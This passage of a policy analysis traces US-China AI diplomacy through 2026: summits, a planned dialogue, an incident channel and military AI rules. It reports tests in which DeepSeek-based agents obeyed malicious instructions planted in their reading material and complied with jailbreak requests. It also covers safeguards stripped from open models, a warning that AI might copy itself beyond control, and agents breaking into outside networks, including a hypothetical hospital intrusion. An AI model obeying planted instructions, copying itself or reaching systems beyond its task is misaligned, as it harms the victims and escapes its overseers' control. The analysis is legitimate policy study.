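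In early 2025 several Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, also formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, through which they could meet foreign counterparts. The association is a network without a regulator's powers, but in August 2024 Sheehan had found no Chinese equivalent of the British and American safety institutes.

In September 2025 the Chinese authorities published an updated safety framework. It warns that AI could make it easier to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that a system might copy itself beyond human control. It also acknowledges that open models, which Chinese companies favour, help misuse spread. The framework is guidance, and China's binding rules are much less specific about extreme risks. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls in general terms for monitoring and assessing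 the risks of AI. The Cyberspace Administration has also proposed rules for humanlike AI, out of concern that users may become addicted to or dependent on it.

After Bletchley, changes in domestic policy were the best sign of whether a government was truly worried about AI risk. By that measure Beijing had become more concerned, though its research and guidance had changed more than its requirements for companies. American tests suggested that the smaller change in requirements mattered. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers. In one test, evaluators gave AI agents ordinary tasks and planted malicious instructions in the material the agents would read. Agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 followed those instructions 12 times as often as agents running on leading American models. In another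 test, evaluators made harmful requests using common techniques for bypassing safeguards. The DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of them, and comparable American models with 8 per cent.

The centre had an interest in the result. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, and it was carrying out a plan aimed at American dominance. But the gap is too large to dismiss as a matter of presentation, and the Shanghai lab's findings do not contradict it.

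Better training would narrow the gap without closing it. A developer can train a model to ignore instructions hidden in a web page, which protects honest users. But criminals who download an open model can remove its safeguards, however the developer trained it.

### Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and presented it as unusually strong at offensive hacking, according to Nihon Wire's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Think Tank's Request for Access* (2026). Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws, and Singer writes that it and other new models had found some that experts had missed for decades. Whoever finds such a flaw can report it to the software's maker for repair, or keep it secret and use it to break in.

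For that reason, Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave selected institutions early access through Project Glasswing so that they could find weaknesses in their own systems first. Fortune (2026) reported that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, eventually took part.

That April, a representative of a Chinese think tank also pressed Anthropic's staff for access to Mythos, at a closed Track II meeting that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in Singapore. The staff refused. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* relays a *New York Times* report that the exchange alarmed officials at the US National Security Council when they heard about it. American officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, though this seems to have been their inference.

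China would have made the same request whether it wanted the model for attack or for defence. Lee says Chinese officials at first suspected that the claims about Mythos were hype, or a pretext for shutting China out. They then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telephone networks, infrastructure and logistics exposed. Paul Triolo, also writing for DigiChina, argues that Washington should at least consider letting China share in the model's defensive uses.

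The problem with Triolo's idea is that a list of unrepaired flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Harold Agnew's argument for helping China with warhead locks is weaker when applied to Mythos, because a lock cannot be used against the country that supplied it. A more modest option would be to report the flaws to the software's makers. Chinese users of widely used programs would then get the same repairs as everyone else, and nobody would have to give Beijing the model.

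Mythos also brought the US Treasury into AI policy. Banks rushed to repair their systems, and officials warned that criminals or terrorists could use such a model to disrupt the financial system. Lawder reported for Reuters that the Treasury worked with the 11 largest banks and planned to work with smaller ones too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already running the trade negotiations with China, and David Sacks, who had led AI policy at the White House, had moved to an advisory role in March. When the two governments began to consider talks on AI, Bessent was an obvious person to lead them.

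Mythos plausibly triggered those talks, and Lee thinks it at least partly explains the momentum before the summit. But the October truce had already made a presidential visit possible, and AI would probably have come up in some form without Mythos. The model gave officials a specific danger to discuss that threatened Chinese banks as much as American ones, and it weakened the view that extreme risks were only theoretical.

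### What officials expected to discuss

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 6 May that the two governments were considering official discussions of AI. Bessent would lead the American side, but Beijing had not yet chosen a counterpart, according to Reuters' *US China weigh launch of official discussions on AI*. *Trump and Xi put AI on the Beijing summit agenda*, a second-hand account of the *Journal*'s report, lists the subjects as unpredictable behaviour by AI models and autonomous military technology.

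American officials were more cautious when they briefed reporters four days later. They were increasingly concerned about the advanced models that Chinese developers were building, and wanted the leaders "to see if we should establish a channel of communication", according to an official quoted in *Trump and China's Xi set for talks spanning Iran, nuclear, trade* (Hunnicutt and Bose, 2026). The official also said that China had privately ruled out discussing nuclear arms control. *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (Chatham House, 2026) did not include AI in its list of the concrete results that Washington wanted, which were a steady supply of rare earths, a board of trade and Chinese promises to buy American goods.

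### Bessent's protocol

Trump and Xi held their main talks in Beijing on 14 May. That day Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. In little more than a week, the publicly reported subject had changed from unpredictable models and military technology to the use of AI by criminals and terrorists.

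The Fudan researchers noticed that this choice of subject steers the dialogue away from what the two countries' armed forces and intelligence services do to each other. The subject is also a danger on which the two governments' interests overlap. But a serious protocol would require China to give up more than the United States. The leading American companies mostly keep their strongest models on their own servers and can refuse a customer, as Anthropic did in Singapore. Several leading Chinese developers publish theirs for anyone to download. Once a Chinese model could match Mythos, keeping it from criminals would mean not publishing it, and Beijing has made open models part of its appeal to developing countries.

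Bessent gave a second reason for the talks. The United States could have "wholesome discussions" with China because "we are in the lead", he said, and he doubted the discussions would happen if China had the same lead (CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026)). There is some sense in this, because a government that is well ahead can discuss safety without seeming to plead for time and is less likely to be embarrassed by needing to learn from its rival.

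But the size of the lead was disputed. The Fudan researchers cite Stanford University's AI Index, which found that in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences between answers. CSIS measured the American lead in months. The Stanford figure predates Mythos, and Arena is a poor measure of hacking ability, so the lead in dangerous capabilities may have been larger. Still, American officials had cited concern about Chinese models as a reason for wanting a channel, and that concern makes more sense if China is close behind.

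Bessent also said that the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules for AI and then "roll those out to the world". He was speaking to an American audience, but this is an odd way to describe a protocol that China is supposed to help write. The Fudan researchers saw the same interview as the first time the United States had publicly acknowledged China as an equal competitor, although Bessent had also called the Chinese "substantially behind us". Beijing could welcome the status that came with the talks without accepting Bessent's account of their purpose.

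### Licences but no chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was not on the first list of business leaders for the trip but boarded Trump's plane during a refuelling stop in Alaska. His presence led people to expect progress on the H200 chip. But the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told Bloomberg that the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting". On the flight home Trump told reporters that the H200 "didn't come up", then moments later said "yeah, it came up". In the transcript published by Senate Democrats, he adds that the Chinese had chosen not to buy the chip because they wanted to develop their own.

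So, unlike at Geneva, chips did not crowd out the discussion of AI safety, though they could do so again. The Fudan researchers call chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of each side's sincerity in AI talks. This test has some merit, because outsiders can count chips more easily than they can check safety promises. It also resembles the "chips for safety" bargain that Singer still thinks Washington should reject.

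### Five days of differing accounts

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts of the leaders' meetings, and neither mentions AI. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the readout of the main talks, lists areas for more cooperation, including health, agriculture, tourism and law enforcement. *President Xi Jinping Holds a Private Meeting* (2026), the account of the next morning's meeting, covers the garden in more detail than technology.

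Trump spoke next, saying on the plane on 15 May that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". A reporter asked what kind, and he answered, "The standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." He said "Could be" when asked whether he meant biological, nuclear and cyber risks.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 17 May, covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, new boards for trade and investment, and positions on Iran and North Korea. It does not mention AI. The next day, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the American list. He referred to dialogue on diplomacy, trade, military matters, law enforcement and "other fields" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 18, 2026*, 2026).

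When CCTV asked Guo directly about AI on 19 May, he said that the two presidents had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026). Xinhua's English version, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), has "hold" instead of "launch". Both translate the same remark, so the difference probably means little, though "launch" suggests that the Geneva talks had not started a dialogue. When CSIS reviewed the summit soon afterwards, the US government had not published a similar statement.

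### Why only China published the agreement

Bessent and Trump had both said in public that the leaders discussed AI, although the White House fact sheet does not mention it. One explanation is that the White House wrote the fact sheet for voters. Its title refers to deals for "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry", and a dialogue with Beijing on AI would not increase farm exports. But the fact sheet also covers Iran and North Korea, so it was not limited to trade.

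Domestic politics may also have made the White House reluctant. Semafor found senators divided, though not along party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks, and Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China could be trusted and thought the channel would probably lead to theft of intellectual property. The administration was also accusing Chinese companies of copying American models, which gave it a reason not to publicize that it would soon exchange information with their government.

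The best-supported explanation is that the two sides had settled little by the time Trump left. His officials had arrived undecided on whether to set up a channel. He said "possibly" and then "probably" on the way home, and on 18 May the Chinese spokesperson did not mention the subject, though he had an easy opportunity. Officials may have agreed on the terms over the following day, or Beijing may simply have decided that it wanted the announcement. China's state broadcaster asked the question, so the ministry had probably prepared the answer.

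The fact sheet is also a poor guide to what China accepted on North Korea. According to the White House, the presidents "confirmed their shared goal to denuclearize North Korea". When CCTV asked Guo to confirm this, he said only that China's policy had not changed. The fact sheet included an agreement that China would not confirm and left out one that China announced two days later.

At Woodside in 2023 the United States published a more specific account than China did. In 2026 only China put the agreement in writing, but the two sides' accounts still differed in subject much as they had in 2023. Guo spoke of promoting AI's development, improving its governance and contributing to social progress, and described the two countries as "leading AI powers". He did not mention misuse, non-state actors or a protocol, which were almost all that Bessent spoke about. The only point common to both accounts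 was that officials would meet.

China's announcement fits the view that status motivated its conduct at Bletchley, because a dialogue between the two leading powers confirms its rank even before they agree on an agenda. The tests in Shanghai and the request for Mythos suggest that China also had more practical reasons. Concern about its own exposure and a wish for recognition would each lead it to accept the talks, but whom it needed to send and what it needed to ask for would depend on which mattered more.

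The agreement committed neither side to much. Bessent's protocol was a reported understanding. Neither government had announced a date, agenda or Chinese lead for the dialogue, so neither could yet be accused of breaking its word. The dialogue was still only a plan on 21 July, when Reuters reported that the two sides would hold it. Trump confirmed the report two days later, according to Asia Times.

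## The Washington and Shenzhen meetings, June to December 2026

Events made the subject of the planned AI dialogue more urgent. Over the summer of 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into the systems of outside organisations. Staff of AI companies published an open letter on pacing, or deliberately moderating the speed of frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. By late November, Trump and Xi had met twice more, and their governments had published matching sentences about AI for the first time since Trump returned to office.

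It is hard to prove that the incidents or the letter influenced either government. The best sign that the incidents mattered is that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent broadened what he wanted to discuss. In May he had spoken only of misuse, and of keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. By late September his possible topics also included loss of control, with protocols for dealing with uncontrollable autonomous agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Pacing was not added, because Trump rejected any slowdown.

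### The New York talks

On 20 September, three days before Xi arrived for a state visit, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York. In May Beijing had not yet chosen anyone to deal with Bessent on AI, but it now used He Lifeng, who already negotiated with him on tariffs. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Bessent focused on creating the incident channel. China Daily called the talks candid, in-depth and constructive, and "candid" in diplomatic language usually means that the two sides disagreed.

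The same round of talks prepared a cut in tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Having the trade negotiators also handle AI has some advantages. Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and already meets regularly with He. But the negotiators could stop talking about AI when they fall out over trade.

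### Xi's visit and Trump's reply

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September for his first state visit to Washington in 11 years. The previous one had produced the promise on commercial hacking. In the White House talks on 24 September, he said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, and should work together to prevent misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. He also said that the leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. The heads of OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Meta attended the White House dinner, according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*.

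Trump gave reporters a different view on 26 September. Besides ruling out "brakes", he said that China wanted "to stop our progress" because the United States was ahead. He also opposed sharing, saying, according to CBS News, that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" and that he was "not looking to open it up".

Trump's refusal to slow down did not undermine the new dialogue, since nobody had proposed it as a way to slow AI development. His reluctance to share was a more direct problem. The dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risk, and a government that warns another about an incident reveals something about the system that caused it. Trump may have meant only that he would not share models and research, in which case officials could still compare testing methods. Xi's preference for sharing was also self-interested, because the country that is behind gains more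 from it.

### The two governments' lists

The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on Friday 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) on Saturday. The American wording below comes from Tulsa Today's reprint, *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

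| Subject | White House fact sheet | Chinese foreign ministry's list |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | An "SI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026" | An "AI Dialogue" with the same purpose and the next exchange "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention |
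| Military crisis memorandum | No mention | The two militaries will conclude one "as soon as possible" |
| Nuclear arms control | Trump advocated talks with Russia and China | No mention |
| Iran | It "can never have a nuclear weapon" | It should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons |

The two governments' sentences on the dialogue and the incident channel are the same except for the name of the technology and one preposition. Officials must have worked on them together, as they had in 2015 on the promise about hacking. At Woodside the two governments had described their planned talks differently, and in May only China had put anything in writing. The phrase "risks and benefits" covered the subject each side had stressed in May.

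The difference between "in November" and "by November" matters a little, because "by" would also allow a meeting in October. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that the two governments counted the New York talks as the first. Yeni Şafak, however, described the November talks as the inaugural ones.

Neither list defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. Berkowitz pointed out the same weekend that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what the two sides would tell each other. Suppose an American company's AI agent enters a Chinese hospital's network and the company stops it within an hour. The texts do not settle whether Washington should call Beijing, or whether the answer would change if an intelligence agency had sent the agent. They also do not name the office that would take the call.

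The two governments also saw different purposes in the dialogue. On 28 September the Chinese spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it an "important pathway" for global AI governance and said that the United Nations should play the central role. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. So Beijing could present the talks as a step towards global rules, while Washington could treat them as a way to manage risk without such rules. They can meet on those terms, but they would probably disagree about what to do with the results.

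### A name that one side agreed to

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. After meeting Xi, he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name "super intelligence", according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*. The White House then listed use of the name among the things the two leaders had agreed on.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson did not confirm that China had agreed. According to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), the spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the choice, and that the parties could communicate more and "seek consensus" as the technology developed. This implies that they had not yet agreed. The ministry's own list also used "AI" throughout. Xi may have said something polite that Trump took for agreement.

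The name is a minor matter, though it is confusing because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and Washington now applies nearly the same word to an ordinary chatbot. The disagreement is more useful as evidence that the administration reported as agreed something China had only said it respected. That is a reason for caution about Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting two months later.

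### The military memorandum

China announced more about military communication than the United States did. Its foreign ministry put the proposed memorandum in a separate paragraph after the eight results, but did not explain whether the memorandum would create a new communication line or set rules for the existing ones.

The two sides had not signed the memorandum by 16 November. China had proposed it and wanted it, according to Kommersant's summary of reporting by Hong Kong's South China Morning Post. The Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much it should cover. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Pentagon then said the two sides agreed on the importance of practical steps to reduce risk and had discussed additional channels.

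For decades, Washington generally wanted better crisis lines and Beijing resisted them, so China's new interest is worth taking seriously. However, a signed agreement would not prove that an officer will answer the phone. Experts cited in the same report say that the existing arrangements suit accidental collisions at sea or in the air but are poorly suited to a nuclear crisis or a confrontation over Taiwan.

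Neither government has linked the memorandum to AI. A rule on military AI would still fit better there than in a dialogue led by trade negotiators, because the armed forces would be parties to the memorandum and would have to carry out the rule.

### Bessent's speech

On 10 November Bessent described the dialogue in more detail to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. The two sides would compare ways of testing models and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also warned the committee to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

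He had talked in May of spreading American values but now spoke of exchanging best practices, which China could plausibly join. The exchange also fits Trump's remarks in September if Americans share their methods but not their models. Even sharing methods may be difficult, since a developer can use a test for dangerous hacking skills to learn which skills to train.

Bessent's remarks also give the latest clear information about the incident channel. The two countries were still establishing it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, so it was evidently not in service six weeks after the leaders agreed on it.

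### The rule on remote access

On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that tightened the chip controls. This was six days after the speech and three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could often rent one in an overseas data centre. The rule restricts that access too, according to The Straits Times.

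Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent saw no conflict between the rule and the AI dialogue he was preparing. He told CNBC that the race and the limits on military use were "two very different" matters and that the United States had to stay ahead.

The rule also came after Bessent had publicly faulted the Commerce Department for leaving a company off a trade blacklist, so Beijing could see that American officials were arguing about chips.

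China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport, breaking nearly five decades of precedent. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Beijing blamed divisions within the administration for the new curbs and saw Trump as its "best option" for stopping more of them.

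Military contacts also continued. Officers from both countries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November for their annual maritime safety talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Beijing had cancelled such talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. This time it kept its protest out of the military relationship, although the comparison is imperfect because Taiwan is a more sensitive subject than chips.

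### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit, and then had an unplanned lunch that kept Vladimir Putin waiting. They agreed to draw up an action plan for their "constructive, strategically stable relationship", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries would also cooperate more on AI and drug control.

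Trump's own comments were more favourable to regulation than in September. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes him telling reporters the next day that "whoever wins SI wins". A president who believes that will probably accept only safeguards that do very little to set back whoever is ahead.

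On the same day Bessent announced the understanding on military AI. He described it in three ways during one interview, and they do not mean the same thing:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

Navies already have guns that can fire at incoming missiles without an order, because a sailor would react too slowly. The first version would forbid an AI system from controlling such a gun in that mode. The other two probably would not, because shooting down one missile is not a major operation. An officer who launches a thousand drones and lets software choose their targets for the next six hours would violate the first version but comply with the third, because a person was involved in the launch. Whether this would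 violate the second depends on what "autonomous" means.

All three versions would allow a general to approve a machine's recommendation after ten seconds' thought. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council had a similar concern when he called for clear limits on which decisions must be left to humans. He told VOA that deadly AI mistakes would "happen repeatedly until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

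Xinhua's account, carried by Global Times, is much more general. In it, Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is a recommendation, and Xinhua does not report that Trump agreed to it. The recommendation covers all AI and does not mention armed forces. It is close to what Wu Zhaohui said at Bletchley in 2023, so Xi could make it without a change in policy.

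Beijing may still have accepted the military rule privately. After Lima, it published the wider language on military AI only in a secondary text. But no comparable text seems to have followed Shenzhen, and the rule would go much further than the Lima statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In February 2026, both governments had also declined to endorse the A Coruña summit text, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons.

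On 30 September, days after Xi's visit, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. People could still be kept in charge of major operations under such a command, but its officers would need to know which operations count as major. The Epoch Times, for which Frudd wrote his report, asked the White House for more about the agreement and had no response by publication. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills intended to preserve human judgment in warfare, but Congress has not passed either.

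The two leaders probably agreed orally on a principle about as broad as Xi's published sentence, and Bessent then described its military side more precisely than they had. That would explain why he gave three versions of it. If they did agree on a specific rule, it is hard to understand why neither government included it in its texts, since Bessent considered it one of the main achievements of the trip.

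### The declaration with Putin

That afternoon the US, Chinese and Russian governments issued nearly identical versions of a declaration, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). The main difference was the order of the names. The declaration followed a meeting of Trump, Xi and Putin, the first ever between the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers.

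Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, whose four points cover reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear risk. On nuclear risk, the leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", words that American and Soviet leaders agreed on in 1985. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date.

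The published declaration does not mention AI, although Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that the three leaders also pledged closer cooperation on it. They may have discussed the subject. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), but that remark was about Xi, not Putin.

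The passage on nuclear risk would have been an obvious place to repeat what Washington and Beijing had both said in Lima, that people, not machines, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Russia is the most likely obstacle, since it had opposed similar wording in international bodies. But Russia could not have stopped the United States and China from publishing their own sentence on military AI. They had drafters and translators at hand and were preparing another text for release that day.

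Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association in Washington, welcomed the line on nuclear war but said, "We need much more than rhetoric."

### Did the November exchange take place?

Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue by the end of November. This is mild evidence that none took place, because they announced other meetings that month. Both confirmed the military working group's talks, although the Chinese defence ministry took ten days to do so. China's commerce ministry disclosed that the Board of Trade, which also came out of the year's summits, had met by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Both governments would also have had a reason to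 announce an AI session, since it would have shown progress on their leaders' promise.

Officials may have met quietly. The governments could also argue that the leaders held the exchange. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the promised exchange was probably the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi did talk about AI there, so on a generous reading they kept their word. But a few minutes of talk between presidents, in a meeting that also covered Taiwan, Iran and farm exports, cannot replace specialists comparing tests.

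There is even less public evidence of the incident channel. Neither government seems to have announced that it is open or said who runs it. It could exist in some basic form, such as two telephone numbers, without outsiders knowing. Until one government confirms that the channel is open, the safest assumption is that it is still being set up, as it was on 10 November.

### Miami and the year's results

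Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, at Trump's golf club in Miami. Beijing said in September that Xi intended to come. The two leaders are likely to focus mostly on trade. Their truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and Garcia Herrero thinks Xi's team must "negotiate night and day" with friendly American officials before the summit to prevent more chip controls. By early December the two governments had apparently not announced any new AI text for the summit.

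The table scores the main outcomes of 2026 so far on the four conditions for a meaningful statement.

| Outcome | Both publish the same commitment | Some conduct would break it | It asks for something new | Outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol on non-state actors (May) | No, only Bessent described it | Unclear without a text | Yes, especially for developers of open models | No |
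| AI dialogue (May and September) | Yes | Barely, since almost any conversation counts | A little, after two years without official talks | Only if a government announces a session |
| Incident channel (September) | Yes | Barely, without a deadline or a definition | Possibly, since a warning embarrasses the sender | They could learn that it had opened, but not who used it |
| Military crisis memorandum (September) | No, only China listed it | Only after a long delay | Unclear until there is a text | Yes, if the two sides publish it |
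| The name "super intelligence" (September) | No | Yes, writing "AI" | Yes, but nothing of value | Easily |
| Human involvement in military action (November) | No, only Bessent described it | Yes, but which conduct depends on his wording | Probably | Hardly |
| Declaration with Russia (November) | Yes | Yes, but only a nuclear war or a refusal to talk | Little | Only whether the dialogue meets |

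The easiest commitment to check is also the least important. If China did agree to say "super intelligence", it broke that agreement within a day in its own list.

Bessent's two unwritten understandings would require the most from both governments. Keeping strong models from criminals would restrict the open releases that several Chinese developers depend on, and a strict rule on military AI would limit both armed forces. The dialogue and the channel, which both governments put their names to, require much less. One would expect this of cheap talk, but cautious negotiators also start with easier commitments.

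The incident channel's score could rise fastest. The two governments have already published the same sentence about it, and they would meet the second condition once they defined an incident and set a deadline for reporting one.

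## What the two governments could agree on next

Five agreements are worth considering next. Three would build on the results of 2026: a working incident channel, an exchange of methods for testing dangerous capabilities, and a written rule on human control of military AI. A joint statement on loss of control would require more of the two governments, and an agreement on pacing would require much more. Specialists disagree about how many of the five are achievable, and about whether the two governments should bargain over AI safety at all.

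### Whether to bargain

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues for "AI safety in parallel". Each government would reduce risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and the two would meet to compare what they had learned. Without such contact, he thinks, each will assume that the other has abandoned caution to win. He doesn't expect the two sides to trust each other. An American official can't rely on a Chinese claim to take some danger "very seriously", but over several meetings the official can usually tell whether the people making the claim have thought hard about it.

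MacCarthy and Schonander adopt Sheehan's framework and would keep negotiation out of the talks. The analyst Paul Triolo wanted a crisis mechanism, with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled hacking and model theft, but MacCarthy and Schonander thought this was more than the next phase could deliver. About ten weeks later, the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel, the easier half of Triolo's proposal.

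Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, thinks that serious safety will eventually require limits on both countries. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he estimates that China is eight months behind the United States and says that much tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He thinks Beijing would then fear American AI enough to negotiate an agreement, and would comply with it for fear of being caught breaking it. He adds that Washington and Moscow achieved nothing substantive in nuclear talks until the Cuban missile crisis, then signed a hotline agreement and a test ban within nine months, but China's leaders have no memory of a comparable crisis.

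McGuire does not explain why the United States would still accept limits on itself if it were two years ahead. Pressure on China also has a mixed record. The threat of sanctions helped produce the 2015 promise on hacking, but the chip controls have so far led China to complain and build its own chip industry, without making any concessions on safety.

These writers disagree more about the theory than about the next meeting, since McGuire also wants a narrow dialogue that leaves chips out. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, favours talks and crisis channels too, but worries in *AI Dialogue with China* that finance ministries will sign binding commitments because they look like summit results.

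Chinese scholars mostly want practical cooperation on a few subjects. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has called a sweeping framework "unrealistic", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter published after the May summit. It also quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who says China would exchange testing methods and incident reports but would not accept "being folded passively" into rules written by the United States alone. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) asks Washington to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions just before a round of talks, and says that Beijing has yet to set out a clear agenda of its own.

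### A working incident channel

Both governments have an interest in a channel that helps them avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. Xiao warns that a government may have too little time or information to tell a malfunctioning AI system from a hostile one, and could retaliate for something nobody intended. She would start with named emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and gradually develop them into a fuller crisis mechanism.

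Suppose an American software company sets an AI agent to look for weaknesses in the company's network. The agent finds a password that also opens a supplier's system, and from there it reaches a hospital in Chengdu. It overloads the records system, and doctors can no longer see test results. The company notices after three hours and shuts the agent down. The hospital can see only that an intruder was working from American servers, faster than a person could.

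Neither government has published rules for such a case. A workable set might look like this:

| Deadline, counted from when the company confirms the breach | Who contacts whom | With what facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The company calls the US contact point | What the agent did and whether it has stopped |
| 3 hours | The US duty officer calls the Chinese duty officer | That a private company ran the agent, when the intrusion began, which internet addresses it came from, and how to reach the engineers |
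| 12 hours | The Chinese contact point replies | Whether patients are in danger and whether the intrusion continues |
| 72 hours | Washington writes to Beijing | What the agent read, changed or left behind, and which flaw it used |
| 30 days | Each government publishes a count | One more incident sent, one more received |

The American side calls first because the company knows what its agent was doing. But the hospital may notice the problem before the company does, so the Chinese officer also needs the right to call and ask whether an American system is responsible, and to get an answer within hours, even if the answer is that American officials are still checking.

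The call might never happen, because the company may not tell its own government. Disclosure would bring lawsuits and bad publicity, and the company might think a quiet repair was kinder to everyone. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government data portal, and the government of Australia, a US ally, did not learn of it until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026).

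If the company does report the breach, it is unclear who should call Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models, let alone for diplomacy with China about their risks. It also lists eight Chinese bodies with a stake, including the internet regulator, two security ministries and the armed forces. Xiao describes a related "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who understand frontier systems mostly work in companies and universities, while those who can act in a national crisis work in government.

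Intelligence work raises a harder problem, because an American officer can't promise that the intruder wasn't a spy's tool without asking the intelligence agencies. And if the United States denies involvement in nine cases and says nothing about the tenth, it has in effect admitted to the tenth. The two governments could avoid this by limiting the channel to systems run by private companies and refusing to comment on anything else. That would leave out the most dangerous intrusions but still cover the most likely accidents.

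Beijing has its own reasons not to reply. The duty officer may lack authority to speak, or the leadership may refuse to answer in protest, as happened with earlier hotlines. Security officials might prefer to watch the intruder or to publicise the case as an American attack. A reply would also show Washington how much Chinese defenders can detect.

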